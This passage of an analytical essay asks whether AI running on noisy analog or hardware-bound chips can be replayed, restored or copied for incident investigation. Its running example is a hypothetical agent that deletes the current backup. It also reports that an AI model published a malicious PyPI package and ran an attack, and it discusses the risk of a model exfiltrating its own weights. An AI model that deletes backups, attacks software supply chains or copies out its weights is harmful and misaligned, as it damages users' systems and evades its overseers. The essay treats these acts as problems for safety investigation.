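A tenth of a step may also be too low an estimate of the noise. For two layers of a small speech-recognition network on BrainScaleS-2, Summ and colleagues estimated noise of 1.5 and 1.7 steps. If those figures reflect noise alone, two readings of the same output would agree less than a fifth of the time.

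Rerunning a model on an analog chip therefore almost certainly won't give a bit-exact replay. It may still give a token-exact one, as long as the noise doesn't change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied.

### Missing records and physical noise

The noise on an analog chip would differ from one run to the next even if an engineer restored every setting, including the temperature. On a GPU, by contrast, the variation comes from settings such as the batch size and the kernel, which an operator can record or keep constant.

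She could, however, recover the original run exactly if the operator had saved every converter reading, because the readings include the noise's effects. She would feed them to the digital parts of the system. For Llama-3 8B, this would mean saving at least 1.4 million readings per token, or 1.4 megabytes at 8 bits each. A 1,000-token answer would take up 1.4 gigabytes, plus the readings for the prompt. As with any playback, the recording would be no use for testing a changed prompt.

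### Averaging and noise-aware training

Chip designers mostly want answers that are equally good every time, which doesn't require identical numbers. They can make results more consistent by averaging repeated measurements. If the noise in each of *n* readings is independent, the noise in their average is smaller by a factor of √n. BrainScaleS-2 can send the same input several times within one measurement, and Summ and colleagues used two or four repeats in each layer of their speech network.

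Averaging makes two runs more similar, but making them identical takes far more of it. In the converter example, averaging 100 currents before rounding would reduce the noise from 0.1 to 0.01 of a step. Any one output would then differ between the two runs only about 1% of the time, but the chance that all 4,096 match would still be about 10⁻²⁰. Raising that chance to 50% would require averaging about 440,000 currents for each output, which would use many times more energy than the analog hardware saves.

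Repeating a measurement does not remove the error caused by mismatch, because that error is the same in every reading. It also does not remove noise that stays nearly the same from one repeat to the next, such as a slow change in the supply voltage.

A neural network averages out some noise itself, because each neuron combines signals from many others. Semenova, Porte and colleagues analyzed a simple network with two middle layers of 200 neurons in *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* (2019). Noise that was independent in each neuron mostly cancelled out between layers, but noise that affected a whole layer at once did not. Noise in the final layer also reached the output in full, because no later layer could average it.

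Noise-aware training adds random errors during training so that the model learns weights that still work when they are slightly wrong. Büchel and colleagues had Phi-3-mini generate 20 billion tokens of text, then trained a copy with noisy weights to match the original model's probabilities on that text. They also limited the size of the largest weights, which helped even more than the added noise.

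As the table shows, this training recovered much of the lost accuracy. It also reduced the standard deviation of the simulated chips' GSM8K scores from 8.1 points to 1.0. However, two chips with the same score can still get different questions wrong, and they can produce different text even when they reach the same answer.

The benefit depends on training with the right amount of noise. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, point out that a chip's noise changes with temperature and age. In simulations on a set of small images, training at a single noise level achieved 72.3% of the best possible robustness across a range of noise levels. Varying the noise level during training raised this to 97.3%.

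On the real BrainScaleS-2 chip, Summ and colleagues found that a changing noise level was only part of the problem. Heating also moved the chip's fixed errors, so models trained in simulation were most accurate near the temperature at which the chip had been calibrated. Calibrating for the operating temperature and training with the chip in the loop preserved accuracy best, but a model trained in the loop is adapted to that particular chip.

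## What could be replayed of a hardware-bound AI

A model that trains with one analog chip in the loop learns weights that suit that chip's defects. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, took this idea further in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), in a passage that Kleiner (2024) quotes in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*. He imagined cheap hardware whose connections and circuits vary in unmeasured ways, and a learning method that makes use of the variations. Hinton calls the computation mortal because "it dies with the hardware". What such a device learned would be useful only on that device.

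Hinton proposed it mainly to save energy. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), he explains that digital computers need a lot of power and precise manufacturing so that the same model can run on different machines. Low-power analog hardware could do without both, but a new device could acquire the old one's knowledge only by imitating its outputs, which Hinton compares to education and calls slow and painful.

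Much of the energy saving doesn't require giving up the ability to copy weights, however. Ororbia and Friston (2023) write in *Mortal Computation* that moving data between a processor and separate memory chips takes nearly 100 times as much energy as the arithmetic. Analog in-memory chips avoid most of that data movement, even if their weights were loaded from a file. Learning on the chip itself mainly adds tolerance for imprecise manufacturing.

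### How learning becomes tied to one chip

*Memristive, Spintronic, and 2D-Materials-Based Devices to Improve and Complement Computing Hardware*, a 2022 review, notes that no two analog devices are the same, and that training on a device can adapt to its peculiarities without anyone having to model them.

In *Demonstrating Advantages of Neuromorphic Computation*, the BrainScaleS-2 prototype did this while learning a simple version of the video game Pong. It had 32 neuron circuits, one for each column the paddle could move to, and the paddle moved toward the column whose circuit was most active. After 50,000 rounds of learning, the researchers saved the weights, turned learning off and ran 100 tests. On average, the chip aimed well enough to catch the ball from 85% of the ball's possible positions. The researchers then assigned the same weights to the neuron circuits in a random order, which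 is like moving them to a chip with different defects, and the figure fell to 47%. After another 50,000 rounds of learning, it recovered to 81%.

How closely an AI's weights are tied to one piece of hardware depends on how much the hardware varies. In *The Reciprocal tau-Cell*, Jin and Chaffey (2026) simulated a circuit of about 600 transistors that sorts iris flowers into three species. They trained the weights in software, reaching 90% accuracy on the test flowers, then copied them into simulated circuits with random differences between transistors. With the 1.3 millivolts of variation they expected from manufacturing, accuracy was 93.3%. At 5 millivolts, median accuracy fell to 76.7%, and the worst circuit scored 53%. Retraining the four worst circuits in place raised their accuracy from 53–63% to 88–96%.

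In both experiments, the weights were ordinary numbers that an engineer could easily save, but they worked less well on a circuit with different defects.

These systems are tiny compared with a language model, and Hinton notes that no known learning method for analog hardware scales as well as backpropagation, the standard method on digital computers. Researchers are still looking for alternatives. *Local learning with imperfect analog synapses* (Dupuis, Renaudineau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains each layer using only information available in that layer and works even when the chip writes its weights very inaccurately.

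### Two definitions of mortal computation

Kleiner calls a computation immortal if it is built from a fixed set of reference steps, such as the instructions every processor of a certain type can carry out, and mortal if it is not.

He also distinguishes two readings of Hinton's idea. A mortal computation could be an ordinary computation whose details no outside programmer fully knows, or it could rely on physical properties that an ordinary program can't have. The difference matters for replay because, on the first reading, an engineer who measured the device well enough could write a program that does the same thing. Mathematical results that Ulmann and colleagues review support the first reading for practical devices. If an analog machine keeps working under small disturbances, it can't compute anything that a digital computer couldn't, though simulating it may take far too much computing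 power to be practical.

Ororbia and Friston use a narrower definition, which requires a mortal computer to have a boundary with its surroundings and to regulate itself to persist, with hardware and software designed together. Their examples include cultures of living brain cells and an electrochemical device in which iron threads grew between electrodes and dissolved when the current stopped. To restore an earlier state of such a system, an engineer would have to rebuild its physical structure as well as its weights. The Pong chip wouldn't qualify as mortal under this definition, but its learned weights are still largely hardware-bound.

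### The argument against exact replay

Suppose a hardware-bound agent deletes backup-2026. There is a simple argument that nobody could repeat the run exactly:

1. The agent's behavior depends on analog values, such as voltages and currents.
2. Noise makes these values slightly different in every run.
3. Nobody recorded the noise, and nobody can produce the same noise again.
4. Small differences can change what the agent does later.

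The first three steps are enough to rule out a bit-exact replay. The fourth is needed only for the stronger conclusion that the agent might write different text or spare the backup.

Even a single large analog multiplication would almost never give the same readings twice, but the noise may not change which token the agent chooses. Suppose the noise changes the gap between the scores of "2026" and "2025" by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.5. If "2026" is ahead by 3, the noise will reverse the order about once in a billion runs, so the agent will almost certainly delete the current backup again. If "2026" is ahead by only 0.1, the noise will reverse the order 42% of the time.

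A designer could also remove the noise by restoring every value to one of a few levels after each step, as digital circuits do. But this would take extra circuits and energy, and the device would lose the fine physical differences that hardware-bound learning uses.

Whether small differences grow depends on the device. Researchers have studied this in reservoir computing, which uses the response of a complex system, sometimes a physical one, to process signals. *Physical reservoir computing* (2020) requires the system to respond the same way whenever it receives the same inputs, preferably from any starting state. *Consistency in Echo-State Networks* (2019) describes a test in which researchers feed the same signal to two identical copies that start in different states, or repeatedly to one device, and measure the correlation between the responses. Hardware that has no copy can only be tested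 the second way. *Consistency capacity of reservoir computers* (2021) recommends this kind of measurement for physical systems.

A one-number model shows what the test can reveal. Let the device's state *x* change according to

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + u_t + n_t$$

where *u* is the input, *n* is fresh noise with standard deviation *s*, and *a* controls how much of the old state remains. In two runs with the same inputs, the difference between the states shrinks or grows by a factor of *a* at each step, while the noise adds a little more. If *a* is 0.9, old differences die out and the gap settles at a typical size of

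$$s\sqrt{\frac{2}{1-a^2}} \approx 3.2\,s$$

If *a* is 1.1, any difference grows about 14,000-fold in 100 steps. An engineer could therefore hope to get nearly the same behavior from the first device, but not from the second.

An agent that writes text can switch between these two situations, because small differences may die out until one of them changes a token.

If the device learns while it works, noise can also change what it learns. The Pong chip needed noise to learn, because random variation made it try different moves. A noise-free software simulation never did better than chance until researchers added artificial noise. The chip reached similar skill in ten separate attempts, but nobody could have made it repeat any of them exactly.

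### Recording every value

The operator could get around the third step of the argument by saving every converter reading, because the readings include the noise. For Llama-3 8B, the readings would take up about 1.4 gigabytes of storage per 1,000-token answer.

A device that stays analog from input to output would need additional converters to record its activity, and these use energy. Suppose it has a billion neuron circuits, and the converters read each one 1,000 times a second with 8 bits of precision. The recording would grow by a terabyte per second, or about 86 petabytes a day.

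Such a recording wouldn't let an engineer copy the machine, because it covers only one set of inputs. She could train another model to imitate a large collection of recordings, as in Hinton's comparison with education, but that model might not have the fault she is looking for. If the machine picks the wrong backup in 0.3% of cases, a thousand recordings would contain only about three such mistakes.

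### Saving the device's state

Saving the learned weights from time to time would take much less storage. A trillion memory devices at 8 bits each come to one terabyte per snapshot. A thousand converters, each making 10 million readings per second, could measure every device in 100 seconds. This assumes that the designer included wiring to reach every device and that 8 bits are precise enough. Ulmann and colleagues describe analog computers with some of the necessary controls. The integrators in these computers, which add up a signal over time, have one setting for loading a starting value and another for pausing so that someone can read the current value.

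Writing the weights back wears the memory devices slightly. *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks* (2026) puts the life of its devices at roughly one million to one billion write cycles. If each restoration took ten cycles, even the lower figure would allow 100,000 restorations, which is plenty for an investigation. However, a device that learns constantly may already have used up much of its life.

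A snapshot lets the engineer restore the same device, but it doesn't necessarily give her a working copy, as the Pong experiment showed. To make a copy, she would also have to measure how each circuit differs from its design, then simulate those differences or adjust another chip to compensate. If the copy made the same kinds of mistakes about as often as the original, the knowledge would no longer be hardware-bound. So measurement can make such a machine replayable, but only by also making it copyable.

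Exact replay may be impractical for some hardware. Rager and Webster (2023), in *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware*, discuss networks that form when someone puts a drop of liquid containing tiny wires on a surface. The wires land in a different arrangement each time, and current devices have too few working connections to the outside. They warn that simulating physical systems at scale is often infeasible, and that interpreting even a perfect simulation would require new methods.

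### Comparing four machines

Digital models can also be tied to particular hardware. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) describes scrambling a model's weights with a key that comes from the chip. The chip then unscrambles the weights as it runs the model. One possible key is the number of clock cycles a GPU takes to do a series of additions. This identifies a type of chip rather than a single one, since two NVIDIA cards with the same processor took the same number of cycles. Other keys use tiny manufacturing differences that are unique to each chip.

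This table compares such a model with an ordinary GPU model and two analog systems:

| Machine | Can a run repeat exactly? | Can an engineer restore the earlier state? | Can she do many reruns in parallel? | Can she test a fix before use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU model | Yes, with a full record | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a copy |
| Digital model locked to one chip | Yes, on that chip | Yes | Only as many as the chip can handle | Yes, on that chip |
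| Analog chip loaded from stored weights | No | Approximately | Yes, on chips with different errors | Yes, ideally on several chips |
| Device that learned in place | No | Only on that device, from a snapshot | No | Only on that device |

The limits on the locked model apply mainly to customers. A developer who kept the original weights can investigate the model like any other GPU model, or lock another copy to a second chip.

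For the analog chip with stored weights, the engineer can load the same file into 100 chips and run them at once. Each chip will have its own errors from writing the weights, so a failure that appears on only three chips may come from those errors rather than from the model. She should also keep the original chip, without rewriting its weights, until she has finished testing.

Being noisy and being impossible to copy are therefore separate properties. The locked model can repeat its calculations bit for bit but won't work on an unauthorized chip. The analog chip with stored weights never repeats its calculations exactly, but anyone with the file and a suitable chip can make another copy. A device that learned in place is both noisy and impossible to copy.

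Playback works for all four because it doesn't run the model. The engineer can use it even if the device that wrote the recorded command no longer exists.

### When the earlier state is gone

Losing the AI's earlier state would probably hamper an investigation more than losing the ability to reproduce its computation bit for bit. Anthropic found that its research model stopped its attack in only 5.5% of reruns. Those reruns were useful because they differed from one another, and analog noise would have added another source of variation. But every rerun began from the same transcript and weights, and the percentage would have meant little without that common starting point.

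A device that learns from each test starts the next one in a different state. Suppose it has a 70% chance of picking the wrong backup, and each test, followed by a correction, reduces that chance by a tenth of its current value. By the tenth test the chance is down to 27%, and the expected failure rate over all ten is 46%. If the engineer changed the wording of the request halfway through, she might credit the new wording with an improvement that came from the device's learning. With a snapshot to restore before each test, she could start every one at 70%.

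Turning off learning, as the Pong researchers did for their 100 tests, would also help. An operator who notices a failure should do this immediately, before the device adapts to later events. This won't stop the drift in its memory devices or recover the state before the failure if the device has learned since, so the operator also needs to take regular snapshots. If the hardware doesn't allow snapshots, investigators have only the one device to study and can't return it to an earlier state.

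### Learning from animals and people

Psychologists and biologists have always worked with subjects they cannot restore to an earlier state. In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin named Clever Hans appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans was usually right when he could see the questioner and the questioner knew the answer, and usually wrong otherwise. Hans was reacting to small, unintentional movements that people made when he reached the right number. Pfungst found the cause by repeating the test under different conditions.

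This method works when the behavior is a stable habit. An engineer could give a hardware-bound agent two versions of a request in random order, so that gradual learning affects both about equally. The method works less well for a single decision that depended on what the agent remembered or believed at the time. The first test may change that memory or belief, much as viewing a lineup can change an eyewitness's memory.

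Biologists can also study groups of similar animals. Engineers could do the same with devices, changing the training for half of them and comparing the results. In the Pong study, three chips performed similarly, so some results may carry over from one device to another. But if half the devices normally make a mistake and a correction reduces that to one in five, an experiment would need about 40 devices in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. It would show whether the correction usually works, but not why one particular device deleted a backup.

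In some ways, a device would be easier to study than an animal. Neuroscientists can temporarily silence groups of brain cells to see which behaviors depend on them. Jin and Chaffey's circuit already has switches that silence individual cells as part of its learning method. An investigator could use similar switches to turn off parts of a device temporarily and find out which ones contribute to a failure.

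### Is it safer if an AI can't be copied?

Hinton worries about the advantages that digital AI gets from copying. Thousands of identical models can learn from different data and combine what they learn. "Whenever one [model] learns anything, all the others know it," he said, according to MIT Sloan. He believes digital systems may soon be much more intelligent than people, and that people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted to take control. He calls for research on how to ensure that AI systems never want control, and doesn't offer hardware-bound machines as the solution.

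Others see a safety benefit in making models harder to copy. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Kalfus proposes running AI models only on chips with the model's calculations built into the circuits. He argues that this would reduce the risk of a model copying out its own weights to "near-zero", because the weights wouldn't exist as digital data while the model ran. A commenter replied that blocking one way for the weights to get out doesn't justify such a strong claim. The chip's manufacturer would also need the weights to design the circuits, so a thief could still take them from there.

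Clifford and colleagues want to make stolen models less useful and to help developers control where their models run. They warn that none of their locks is secure by itself. The locks also don't stop someone from training an imitation on the model's answers, although this can be expensive. A hardware-bound device that answered questions from the public could be imitated in the same way.

Rager and Webster emphasize the drawbacks of unusual hardware. They argue that models nobody can interpret are harder to audit and may make unintended harmful decisions. They also worry that self-assembling hardware could become cheap enough for hobbyists to make, which would make AI development harder to monitor. People could then spread the instructions for building and training such devices, even though they couldn't copy a trained one.

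The benefit also depends on what kind of harm is most likely. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI over an internet connection and didn't need to copy its weights. A hardware-bound model with the same abilities and connection could have done the same. But if the device had kept learning and had no snapshots, Anthropic couldn't have run the tests that checked its first explanation of the attack.

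Locking a digital model to its hardware seems a better compromise than making it hardware-bound. A company could give customers only locked copies and keep the original weights on a well-guarded system for investigations, where it could rerun a failure thousands of times. A stolen customer copy would be much harder to use, though thieves might still steal the original.
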